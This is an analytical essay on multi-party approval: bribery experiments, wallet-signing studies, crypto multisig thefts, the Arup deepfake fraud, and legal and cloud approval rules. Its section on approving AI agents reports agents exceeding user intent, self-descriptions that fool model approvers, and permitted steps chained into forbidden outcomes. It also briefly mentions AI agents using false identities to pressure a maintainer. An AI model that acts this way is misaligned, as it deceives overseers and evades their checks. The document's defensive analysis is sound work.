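A nurse has no reason to want the wrong dose to go through, but members of a release committee may gain from a release that harms other people, especially if they own shares in the company. Organisations that fear corruption often require two officials to decide together, under the four-eyes principle, so that a briber must win over both.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants, who played a game for small sums of money. The instructions never mentioned corruption. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units, which the computer tripled. An official who accepted could provide a service in return, which cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders.

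If the briber sends 5 units, the official receives 15, pays 4 to provide the service and gains 11. The briber spends 5 and gets 16 in return, so he also gains 11. Outsiders lose 24. The official could earn more in that round by keeping the money without providing the service, but the same people played together for ten rounds, and a cheated briber would probably stop paying.

In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. Each official in a pair first chose without seeing the other's answer. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

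Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to share the bribe and the cost. If two officials each had a 25% chance of agreeing to a deal and decided independently, both would agree about 6% of the time.

Schikora attributes the difference to how the pairs reasoned. Two people were better than one at working out that a steady relationship with the briber would be profitable over ten rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people who would lose. Pairs were particularly likely to provide the service when the bribe was large.

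One version had only 16 pairs and the other had 12. Participants earned about 14 euros on average and faced no investigation or public record, so the percentages do not transfer to a company. The game also rewarded planning ahead, which may have favoured groups in a way that many real decisions would not.

The warning about shared incentives does apply here. A veto protects outsiders only if somebody is willing to use it. If all five members of a release committee expect a bonus when the model earns money, they could discuss the request, persuade one another that the risk is acceptable and give five approvals that pass every check. Recording each member's independent answer before the discussion would not prevent this, since the officials in Schikora's study also gave independent first answers. But a regulator could use the record to see that, for example, three members changed their minds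 after the discussion, and ask why. Including a member who has no stake in the company's profits and can refuse without losing her seat would probably help more than requiring a fourth signature from an employee.

Other experiments have had different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle on the briber's side. It made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten's student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, in which it reduced corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch themselves call their results mixed.

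Repetition alone cannot explain the disagreement, since Schikora's participants also played repeatedly and the pairs became more corrupt. It may matter which side has to decide jointly. In the release example, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's arrangement would mean having two people sign the proposal before it reaches the committee. This would add little work for a company whose managers bring many requests to the same committee, but their experiment gives little reason to expect it to help with a single request.

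### Whether signers understand what they sign

Cryptocurrency owners approve payments much as Schrock's approvers do. A program called a wallet holds the owner's private key, displays a request and signs it if the owner agrees. The display is often hard to read, and an owner who signs the wrong request can lose everything in the wallet.

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced. When reviewing a request, 78% of respondents check the amount and 71% check the recipient's address, but few check the expiry time or the network. 64% said they trust familiar wallets and brands, while 32% said they rely on data they can verify.

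Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests and asked whether they would sign. These are seven of them:

| Request | Would sign | Perceived risk (out of 5) | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast a vote | 70% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Log in to a marketplace | 47% | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| Permit ordinary spending | 43% | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Deal with a suspicious contract | 43% | 2.90 | 3.77 |
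| Permit unlimited spending | 40% | 4.33 | 3.93 |
| Phishing request | 40% | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Move funds between networks | 23% | 3.38 | 4.00 |

Participants refused the phishing request 60% of the time, but they refused to move funds between networks even more often, and they accepted the suspicious contract as often as ordinary spending. They were evidently reacting to how familiar a request looked rather than how risky it was, and they felt confident about their answers either way.

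Participants recognised the request for unlimited spending as the riskiest, yet almost as many agreed to it as to ordinary spending. A clearer display would help people who cannot see the danger in a phishing request, but it may do less for those who recognise a risk and sign anyway.

A quorum is weak protection when individual errors are this common. If each of five members had a 40% chance of approving a deceptive request, and their errors were independent, at least three would approve it about 32% of the time. Committee members should do better, since they have more time and can ask specialists. But a member who looks only at the main terms, such as the number of companies, could overlook the line that switches off a safeguard, just as wallet owners overlook the expiry time.

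Qin and Duan built software that translates a request into plain language and marks its risk in green, yellow or red. They tested it with 128 wallet users, half of whom saw the ordinary screen. Those with the translation were better at identifying risky requests. They also found the requests clearer, felt more confident and reported less mental effort.

The users had no money at stake and no deadline, and each decided alone. The colours also make the result harder to interpret, because a person can refuse a request marked red without understanding it. That is fine as long as the software is right, but if it marks a dangerous request green, a more confident signer may be less likely to question it. A release committee could take the plain-language summary from one program and have a specialist prepare the risk rating separately.

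Committees may also try to confirm a doubtful approval by calling the member. The wallet users judged screens, and the hospital and bribery studies involved no impersonators, so these experiments did not measure how often people recognise a synthetic voice or face in a live call. A committee should not rely on a familiar voice alone. It could call the number recorded at enrolment and ask a question agreed on in person. An impostor would then need to control the phone line, know the answer and imitate the member.

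### Approving what AI agents do

People who supervise AI agents may face far more requests than any committee. A programmer may have to approve each command an agent runs, which can mean hundreds of prompts in one session. People get tired of the prompts and begin to approve them without reading, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt may show a short, ordinary-looking command that starts a script, but the script can contain anything.

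Those reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often review works. But they do suggest that switching off the prompts is an understandable choice, since people would otherwise have to answer hundreds of questions that give them little information.

A passkey that requires a fingerprint makes approvals harder to automate completely, but a tired person can still touch the sensor every time the phone buzzes, without reviewing the request. Sending the committee fewer requests is better protection. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospital policies require double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations. A company could approve reversible changes in advance through a signed mandate and send the committee only irreversible ones. If requests rise from two a month to twenty a day, the company should expect reviews to get worse, even if every approval still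 arrives on time.

The decision also depends heavily on who describes the action to the approvers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used language models as approvers instead of people. The models refused 98% of harmful requests when trusted software described the action, compared with 30% when the agent described it.

A series of actions can cause harm even when each one looks acceptable. An agent might copy a customer list into an empty folder on Monday and give a supplier access to the folder on Tuesday. Somebody could reasonably approve either step alone, but together the two steps give the supplier the list. Action binding does not prevent this, because each approval correctly covers its own action.

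*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The most basic screen left out the details of the action, the relevant policy and the agent's earlier steps. Another added only the details. The remaining two contained identical facts, including the policy and the earlier steps, but one listed the steps in chronological order while the other linked them to the combined consequence. Any difference between those two must therefore come from the arrangement.

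A company could easily repeat that comparison with its own approvers. The 960 decisions came from only 80 volunteers, who made 12 each, so they are weaker evidence than 960 independent decisions would be. The same problem weakened the insulin trial. The volunteers also reviewed requests alone, so the experiment did not test whether a colleague would have noticed the pattern.

A test also needs legitimate requests, because otherwise a member who refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a suitable mix, in which an assistant attempts 11 actions that the task requires and seven that go beyond it. At the end, participants see the actions that ran and mark each as fine, not what they wanted, or uncertain.

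A release committee could ask its members the same final question a month after each decision. If members often say that a release was not what they wanted, there is a problem with either the display or the discussion, however good the signatures are. Their answers would be less reliable if the release had become a public embarrassment, because everyone would then have a reason to remember having doubts.

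## Cases in which valid approvals did not reflect the approvers' decisions

The wallet users in Qin and Duan's experiments had no money at stake. Thefts from shared cryptocurrency wallets show how approvals fail when real money is at stake and someone is trying to deceive the signers. A shared wallet, or multisig, pays out only after a set number of listed keys have signed, so it is in effect a quorum rule in which software executes the payment.

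### What wallet thefts can tell a release committee

These thefts are unusually well documented. A public ledger records each transaction and its signatures, so outsiders can check which keys signed it. The harm is also easy to recognise, because no honest signer would knowingly send customers' money to a thief.

A release committee rarely has such a clear answer, and its members could argue for years about whether giving forty companies access to a model was a mistake. A payment also has only a few fields to check, while a release may depend on hundreds of pages of test results. Many of the signers in these cases were servers that signed automatically, so their failures are evidence about how organisations store keys rather than how people judge requests. Committee members may also profit from a release that harms others, whereas the signers in a theft don't share the proceeds.

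The cases are good evidence of which checks an attacker can get past, but not of how often a committee would decide badly.

### Bybit: a false display

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from its Ethereum cold wallet, a reserve that an exchange keeps apart from its everyday systems. The signers used a web interface from an outside supplier, Safe. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (Yavas and Brömme, 2026) describes how attackers had compromised that interface, which delivered altered transaction data without anyone noticing.

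On the day of the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that the signers had seen the correct destination address on Safe's own website. They believed they were moving money to another Bybit wallet, but the message they signed changed the program that controlled the cold wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

The ledger's checks all passed. The keys belonged to the listed signers, enough signers had approved, and the signatures matched the transaction that ran. Action binding also worked, but it tied the approvals to the attackers' transaction. The signers had no independent way to read the transaction before approving it. Yavas and Brömme also criticise the lack of live monitoring, which might have caught such an unusual approval in time.

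This was a common-cause failure, so adding signers who used the same interface would have provided little protection. Schrock's second screen, which the approval service does not control, is a better safeguard, provided that it shows the transaction in terms a person can judge. A screen that showed only a hash would not have helped Bybit's signers understand what they were approving.

### Drift: approvals collected in advance

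Drift was a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could transfer control of the exchange, with no waiting period. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used approvals from two members to do this.

A Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes that limit by tying the transaction to a stored value, so the signature stays usable until someone changes the value. (This is different from the nonce in FROST, which is a secret number.) Durable nonces help signers who work offline, but they also let an attacker collect approvals and choose when to use them.

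BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain security firm, reconstructs the preparation from the ledger and Drift's own timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attacker |
| 27 March | Drift replaces a council member, which invalidates signatures collected under the old council |
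| 30 March | Another account appears, linked to a member of the new council; the attacker again has two approvals |
| 1 April | The attacker submits both signed transactions and takes control |

The first transaction created the proposal and added one approval. The second, submitted moments later, added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The three remaining members could not object beforehand because the proposal was not on the ledger until the attack began. The attacker then relaxed the exchange's withdrawal protections and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

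The transfer of control was signed with two eligible members' keys. No safeguard checked how old the approvals were or delayed the transfer long enough for anyone to notice it. BlockSec recommends a waiting period for such changes, along with approvals that expire or that the signer can withdraw.

Because the council changed on 27 March, the approvals the attacker used could have been at most about five days old, so only an expiry time shorter than that could have blocked them. A seven-day limit, which might suit a committee reading a long safety report, would have been too long. A 24-hour limit might have worked, unless the attacker could get fresh signatures.

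Changing the council cancelled the earlier approvals, as a change to the list of approvers would in Schrock's design, but the attacker had replacement approvals within three days. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attacker, because members expect administrative requests during a handover. A committee that changes its membership should perhaps warn everyone to be more suspicious of requests that week.

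**It remains unconfirmed what the two members believed.** On 3 April, BlockSec concluded that they had signed misleading requests and that nobody had compromised their keys. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports instead that attackers compromised at least two contributors' devices and used them to obtain the approvals. According to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, Drift said early on that it had no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys. That fits both accounts, since an intruder can misuse a key on its owner's device without copying it.

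A clearer display could help a member reading a misleading request, but it cannot help one whose device signs without showing anything.

Drift later published what The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* calls a full post-mortem. It describes people who posed as a trading firm for about six months, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own. According to Drift, one contributor may have been compromised by copying a code repository the group shared, and another by installing a test version of an app. These possible routes still do not establish what appeared on the signers' screens.

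In May, Drift said the security firm Mandiant had confirmed that a group associated with the North Korean government carried out the attack (PYMNTS, *Drift Issues Bounty on $295 Million Stolen in DeFi Hack*, 2026). That finding does not explain how the approvals came about. Estimates of the loss grew from about $280 million to $295 million.

### Several keys under one party's control

At Bybit, and perhaps at Drift, real signers approved transactions they did not understand. In other thefts, the attacker gained control of enough keys to meet the approval threshold, so nobody with authority over the keys made a decision. This was often possible because one organisation or system had access to all the keys the attacker needed.

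Many examples come from bridges, which move cryptocurrency between blockchains. A bridge typically releases money on one chain after a group of signers confirms a deposit on another. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 bridge incidents between June 2021 and July 2026. In 29 of them, the bridge's code worked as written, and the attacker exploited the way people had set it up. In the costliest group, 11 cases with reported losses of about $1.1 billion, attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release.

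Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*, is the largest of these cases. Its bridge required signatures from five of nine validators, the servers that approved withdrawals. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, held four of the keys and could sign for a fifth validator under a delegation that nobody had cancelled. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis therefore had the five signatures needed to approve withdrawals.

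In March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency. Ahmadvand and colleagues put the loss at $540 million and Yavas and Brömme at about $615 million, probably because they used ether prices from different dates. The bridge correctly checked five signatures but could not check whether they came from five independent parties. The fifth key's authority should already have ended.

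AFX Trade, another cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $24 million in July 2026 in much the same way. Its bridge required two-thirds of the 10,000 votes held by its seven validators. According to BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026), the attacker submitted five valid signatures carrying 7,142 votes. But AFX ran all seven validators itself, and Ahmadvand and colleagues report that one internal control system had privileged access to all of them.

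According to BlockSec, which drew on AFX's post-mortem, someone on Telegram tricked a developer into downloading a project that contained malicious code on 9 July, and the theft followed on 22 July. Halborn, another security firm, attributes the theft to stolen private keys, but BlockSec cautions that the ledger cannot show whether the attacker copied the keys or misused them in some other way. AFX must replace the keys if the attacker copied them, but if the attacker used them through the control system, new keys would be just as exposed until AFX secured that system.

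Unchained reports that AFX's bridge released the money after a 200-second dispute window. Automated monitoring might act in that time, but a person who first has to read an alert and find a colleague probably could not.

The catalogue contains several similar arrangements:

| Bridge | Signers on paper | Shared control | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | Nine validators, five needed | One company could use five keys | $540 million |
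| Multichain, 2023 | Several computers sharing one signing key | One personal cloud account held all of them | $126 million |
| Poly Network, 2023 | A group of key holders | The attacker took a quorum of keys from one software-building system | $4.4 million |
| Force Bridge, 2025 | Four validators, three needed | One operator ran the validators that signed | $3.8 million |
| Shibarium, 2025 | Twelve validators | One cloud account held ten keys | $2.4 million |
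| AFX Trade, 2026 | Seven validators, two-thirds of votes needed | One control system could reach all seven | $24 million |

A regulator who looked only at the second column would find nothing obviously wrong. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that 21 of the 29 weaknesses were visible on the ledger before the attack. AFX was among the other eight, because a ledger does not show who administers the machines behind the keys.

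One proposal is to compare the signers of transfers between blockchains on four points: their organisation, the account their systems run on, the provider they rely on and the software they use to check what happened on the other blockchain. Their independence score is the lowest of the four results. The same test suits a release committee, whose members may work in different departments but use phones managed by one administrator.

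Splitting a single key among several computers did not avoid these problems. Multichain's computers each contributed to a joint signature, but anyone who controlled the cloud account controlled them all. In 2021 an attacker recovered Anyswap's shared signing key from a reused nonce, the same mistake that exposed member 1's share in the toy example. Reusing a nonce violates an assumption behind the security proofs. In May 2026 an attacker used a computer that had newly joined THORChain's signing group to exploit a flaw in the signing software and rebuild the whole key.

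### Signers who received false information

A signer whose key is secure can still approve a theft if someone else controls the information the signer relies on. In seven of the bridge incidents, with losses of about $318 million, signers or their software accepted a forged event as real.

KelpDAO's bridge needed only one automated verifier to confirm a message from another blockchain before releasing money. In April 2026, an attacker corrupted the data feed that the verifier relied on, causing it to confirm a false message, and KelpDAO lost $292 million. A second verifier with its own source of data would probably have disagreed.

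However, independent verifiers do not help when they all apply the same faulty rule. In one of THORChain's earlier losses, in June 2021, the software identified incoming currency by its symbol and credited a worthless token called "ETH" as if it were ether. The remedy was a better rule for deciding what counted as a real deposit. A committee has the same problem when its separate test summaries all rely on one faulty test.

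### Limits that the same approvals can remove

Since some false approvals will get through, Ahmadvand and colleagues also calculate how much a bridge can lose afterwards. Suppose it may pay out an initial allowance C₀, which refills at a rate r, and the operators need time Δ to notice an attack and stop payments. If V is the total at risk, then

loss ≤ min(V, C₀ + r × Δ).

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, a thief could take at most about $1.04 million in one hour ($1 million plus 1/24 of $1 million). In the model, this limit reduces the Ronin loss from $540 million to that amount, assuming the operators stop the bridge within an hour.

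The bound also assumes that the attacker cannot lift the limit. That assumption failed at Drift. The exchange had withdrawal limits, but the two approvals that transferred control of it also gave the attacker the power to relax those limits. The bound then became V, everything within the attacker's reach.

A release committee that limits access to five companies in the first week should therefore not let the same three approvals remove that limit immediately. It could require different approvers for that change, or a delay during which any member can halt it. An alert without a delay may come too late. In four of the seven bridge thefts where Ahmadvand and colleagues could establish the timing, the money left within an hour after a change to the bridge's settings or code.

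### Binance: a preliminary account

On 29 October 2026, the exchange Binance lost 18,270 bitcoin from a hot wallet, which holds money for everyday withdrawals. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (Cui, Zhu and Tang, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary account, in which attackers reached the signing systems outside the normal withdrawal process. This suggests the attackers bypassed the approvals rather than obtaining them, but Binance has not disclosed enough about its signing arrangements to tell which checks ran.

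Cui and colleagues designed a new withdrawal system with this kind of attack in mind, but they decline to claim that any particular protocol would have prevented the theft. That caution is warranted until a fuller account appears. Binance has obtained a $6.5 billion freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, but the order concerns recovering the money and does not address the approvals.

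### Arup: colleagues on a video call

Attackers can also fake a group's agreement without access to anyone's keys. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (synthetic video and audio imitating real people) of the officer and several other colleagues. The employee went on to make 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million.

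The employee, acting as the executor, believed that senior staff had authorised the payments, but nobody entitled to authorise them had done so. The only check on the supposed approvers was whether they looked and sounded right, and they did. Seeing several familiar faces probably made the request more convincing, although one group of fraudsters had produced them all.

Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own records would probably have exposed the fraud. Requiring signatures from enrolled keys probably would have too, because the impostors could imitate faces and voices but did not have the keys. But signatures would not have stopped a fraud like the one at Bybit, where the real signers used their own keys. A company therefore needs protection against both impersonation and displays that misrepresent what signers are approving.

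### Cases that never become public

All these cases came to light because somebody lost money. When an approver spots a false request and refuses it, there is no loss to investigate and the organisation has little reason to publish anything. One exception is the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report that AI agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

The research has the same bias. Yavas and Brömme chose the three costliest incidents they could find, and investigators linked all three to North Korea. Approvals may fail in other ways when the cause is a careless insider or a less capable thief. Ahmadvand and colleagues include seven cases in which nobody lost money, but all seven involved flaws in code. In one case validators stopped the payment, and researchers found most of the other flaws before any attack.

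Nobody can work out from such records how often a quorum fails, because they omit nearly all the requests that approvers handled correctly. Nor can they show that two-of-five is worse than three-of-five, since the wallets that were never robbed are missing from the comparison. They can show where a particular set of approvals went wrong:

| Case | Who gave the approval? | Were they entitled? | Which action did it cover? | Did it still stand? | Was it informed and free? |
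|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | The real signers | Yes | A change that gave attackers control of the wallet | Yes | No, the display was false |
| Drift | Two members' keys; accounts differ on how the attacker got the approvals | The members were | A transfer of control over the exchange | Yes, because it had no expiry time | No, though what the members saw is unconfirmed |
| Ronin | An attacker with five keys | No; one key's delegated authority should also have ended | The attacker's withdrawals | The bridge treated all five as current | No validator made a decision |
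| AFX Trade | An attacker with signing power over five validators | No, though the keys were on the list | The attacker's withdrawal | Yes, through a 200-second window | No validator made a decision |
| KelpDAO | One genuine automated verifier | Yes | A release based on a false message | Yes | No, its data was false |
| Binance | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Withdrawals outside the normal process | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
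| Arup | Impostors on a video call | No | 15 bank transfers | There was no real approval | No, the fraudsters deceived the employee who paid |

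## What boards, regulators, AI developers and cloud services now require

Several laws and commercial services define what counts as a person's approval, but they require very different amounts of proof. A company director in Delaware can approve a decision by typing her name in an email. An employee of an American drug maker who signs an electronic manufacturing record normally needs two credentials, such as a user name and a password. The largest AI developers publish who decides on a release, but their frameworks do not explain how anyone confirms that those people approved it.

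### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

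A broad exception lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match. An auditor can therefore see at least two names, but the Act doesn't say how the system should establish that those people did the checking. One of its recitals suggests that automatic log entries could be enough and that the system's operator may be one of the two, so two logins at the same workstation might satisfy a lenient reading of the Act.

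"Separately" means more than that. Most of the required double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed were primed, so an organisation that wants two independent judgments of a face should hide the first person's answer from the second.

### How a Delaware board consents

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's General Corporation Law governs how their boards act. More than half of the directors must normally attend a meeting (a quorum), and a majority of those present can decide. A nine-member board can therefore act on three votes if only five directors attend.

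To act without a meeting, all nine directors must consent, which Section 141(f) lets them do in writing or by electronic transmission. Section 116 allows electronic signatures, meaning an electronic symbol or process that a person attaches to a document intending to sign it. A typed name can qualify, and the statute sets no procedure for checking who typed it.

Delaware law is more exact about whether a consent is still valid. A director can sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, on a fixed date or when a specified event happens. She can revoke it until then, and it takes effect only if she is a director at that time. To enforce this rule, an executor would need a current list of directors and a reliable way to receive revocations. Schrock's drafts include roughly the same requirements.

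A director with a conflict of interest can't simply abstain from a written consent, because every director must sign it. The board has to hold a meeting instead, or hand the decision to a committee of directors without the conflict.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts the company chose with reasonable care. This is sensible because directors cannot rerun the safety tests themselves. But if one false report leads all nine directors to approve the release, they may all be legally blameless.

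### Signatures that must identify the signer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had detailed rules for electronic signatures in 21 CFR Part 11 since 1997. They cover records that the FDA's other regulations require, such as records of how a company made a batch of medicine. They don't apply to a model release as such, but a developer could copy most of them.

A company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and may never reassign that signature. Unless the signature is biometric, it needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one session needs both components for the first signature and only one for the rest. This saves time on a production line, but a release committee should require both components for every signature.

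Each signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, for example "review" or "approval". Committees often fail to distinguish these two, but a head of security who signs to confirm that she has read the test results has not necessarily agreed to the release.

For action binding, the FDA requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can remove the signature or copy it to another record "by ordinary means". An access-controlled database may satisfy that wording, although its administrator could perhaps still move a signature. A signed hash would give stronger protection. Companies must also cancel lost or stolen credentials and have safeguards that detect attempts to misuse them.

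In the EU, the strongest legal form is a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The eIDAS Regulation sets three main conditions:

- The signature identifies the signer, and any later change to the signed data is detectable.
- A certified device creates the signature, under the signer's control.
- A supervised provider has checked the signer's identity and issued a certificate for the key.

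The provider may hold the signer's key, which is convenient but requires more trust in the provider than a passkey on the signer's own phone does. The certificate normally identifies the signer but doesn't show whether she sits on the release committee.

The legal test for a qualified signature is whether its certificate was valid at the time of signing. Suppose Eli, from the earlier example, signs on Tuesday and reports his phone stolen at 09:00 on Wednesday. His provider has up to 24 hours to publish the revocation, which takes effect only on publication, so an executor that looks up the certificate at 10:00 might still find it valid. Even after publication, his Tuesday signature would pass the legal test.

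That test is right for a contract, which should remain valid even if one party later loses a phone. A pending release needs Schrock's stricter rule of checking the current list of cancelled keys just before acting. A committee that uses qualified signatures should therefore let members report a theft directly to the executor as well as to the provider.

### Who decides at the AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In their 2025 versions they divided the roles as follows:

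| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | How each approval is authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board | Silent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No veto set out; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision first | Silent |
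| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Staff who prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not stated | Silent |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

These rules differ considerably in how many people must approve a decision. OpenAI requires only the chief executive's approval, which the board can reverse, so an attacker who could convincingly imitate the chief executive would need to deceive only the people who carry out the decision. Anthropic requires approval from two officers in specified roles, and no one else can approve in place of either. Google DeepMind does not specify how many council members must support a decision.

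None of the three texts describes how the company confirms a decision-maker's identity or ties the decision to one exact model file. The companies may well have such procedures and keep them private, since publishing them would help an impostor. An outsider who wants to rely on the frameworks has to ask the companies whether these procedures exist and how they work.

She should also ask which version applied on the day of the decision. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025, and Anthropic's version 3.0, built around risk reports and safety roadmaps, took effect in February 2026. The table shows how the companies divided the roles in those texts, and a later decision may have followed different rules. A signed approval that includes a hash of the rules, as in EP-QUORUM, would show which version applied.

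### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

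The board committee's job is to "oversee and receive reports" and to ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That description doesn't include approving releases. The four layers also don't specify who must approve a high-risk action or how a company should authenticate the approval.

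External audits could still help verify these approvals. The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended, and a release approval is a control in the ordinary sense of the word. An auditor could pick ten past releases and ask for the individual approvals behind each. It is uncertain whether auditors will do this because, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord sets no single testing method and no common auditor. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They could use those meetings to decide what evidence of an approval a company should keep, although Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

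### Approval built into cloud services

Cloud companies have to be more exact because their own software carries out the action. AWS and the cloud database company Snowflake both offer multi-party approval, a feature that blocks certain sensitive operations until enough listed people have approved them. At Snowflake, these operations include changes to the guardrails on its AI features.

The AWS details come from *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* and *How Multi-party approval works*, both in the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's documentation. The other details come from Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*.

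| | AWS | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve | People who accepted an invitation to the approval team and log in through AWS's identity service | Listed human users with a second login factor and a confirmed email address |
| Time to respond | 24 hours | 3 days by default, 14 at most |
| Silence | Counts as a rejection | The request expires if too few people approve |
| One refusal | Does not stop the request if enough others approve | Ends the request |
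| After the last approval needed | The operation runs automatically | The requester must submit the identical command within 3 days |
| Changing the approvers | The team must approve | Snowflake blocks some changes and requires approval for others |

The way a service counts refusals affects who can block a request. With three-of-five approval on AWS, it takes three refusals or absences. On Snowflake one refusal is enough, so a thief with a single approver's login could reject every request, but a lone member who spots something alarming can also stop a bad one. On AWS, she would need two colleagues to join her.

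She would also have to be quick. AWS runs the operation as soon as the third approval arrives, without waiting for the other two members to answer. There is no waiting period in which somebody could report a stolen phone, and AWS doesn't email the approvers the result. It does recheck that the requester has permission for the operation.

### The age and wording of an approved command

Snowflake lets the requester run an approved command immediately or later, so it enforces no waiting period, and approvals can be days old when the command runs. With the longest settings, the first approval could be 17 days old (14 days to collect approvals and three to use them). With the default settings, it could be six days old. The approvals in the Drift theft were at most about five days old. Snowflake recommends a collection window of one to three days, and a one-day window would reduce the maximum age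 to four days.

The requirement to submit the identical command is a form of action binding and, as usual, covers only what is in the text. In Snowflake's example, the command activates a customer's encryption key without naming the key. To find out which key it will activate, an approver has to check another record, which somebody might change before the command runs.

### Protecting the approvers' accounts

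An attacker who can't forge an approval may try to take over an approver's account, so Snowflake restricts changes to those accounts. Nobody can delete an approver while she is on an active list. Resetting her password, changing her email address or turning off her second login factor requires approval, and so does changing the single sign-on settings that determine who can log in as her. Every policy must also require approval for changes to the policy itself, so that one administrator cannot switch the feature off.

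On AWS, changes to the team need the team's approval, but the approvers' logins are in a separate service, IAM Identity Center. AWS says an approver becomes inactive if someone deletes or disables their account there. If a team needs approval from three of its five members, an administrator who disabled three accounts could block every request without changing the team's settings. A company should find out who can do this, and whether the same people can reset an approver's credentials.

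In Snowflake, a requester who is a listed approver can count her own approval by default. With the default minimum of two approvals, she therefore needs only one colleague. With a minimum of one, which the software permits, she may need nobody. Snowflake advises customers to require at least two approvals everywhere. A release committee should also switch off self-approval, because it removes the separation between proposer and approver.

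The other is an emergency route. If all approvers are unavailable, or an urgent security incident can't wait, Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal request, so the effective rule is "the listed quorum, or Snowflake Support". An emergency route is probably unavoidable, because without one a mistake in the settings could permanently lock a company out of its own data. But the documentation does not describe how support staff confirm who is asking. A customer should agree on this with Snowflake in advance, because an impostor who can't get past the approvers may well try the support desk.

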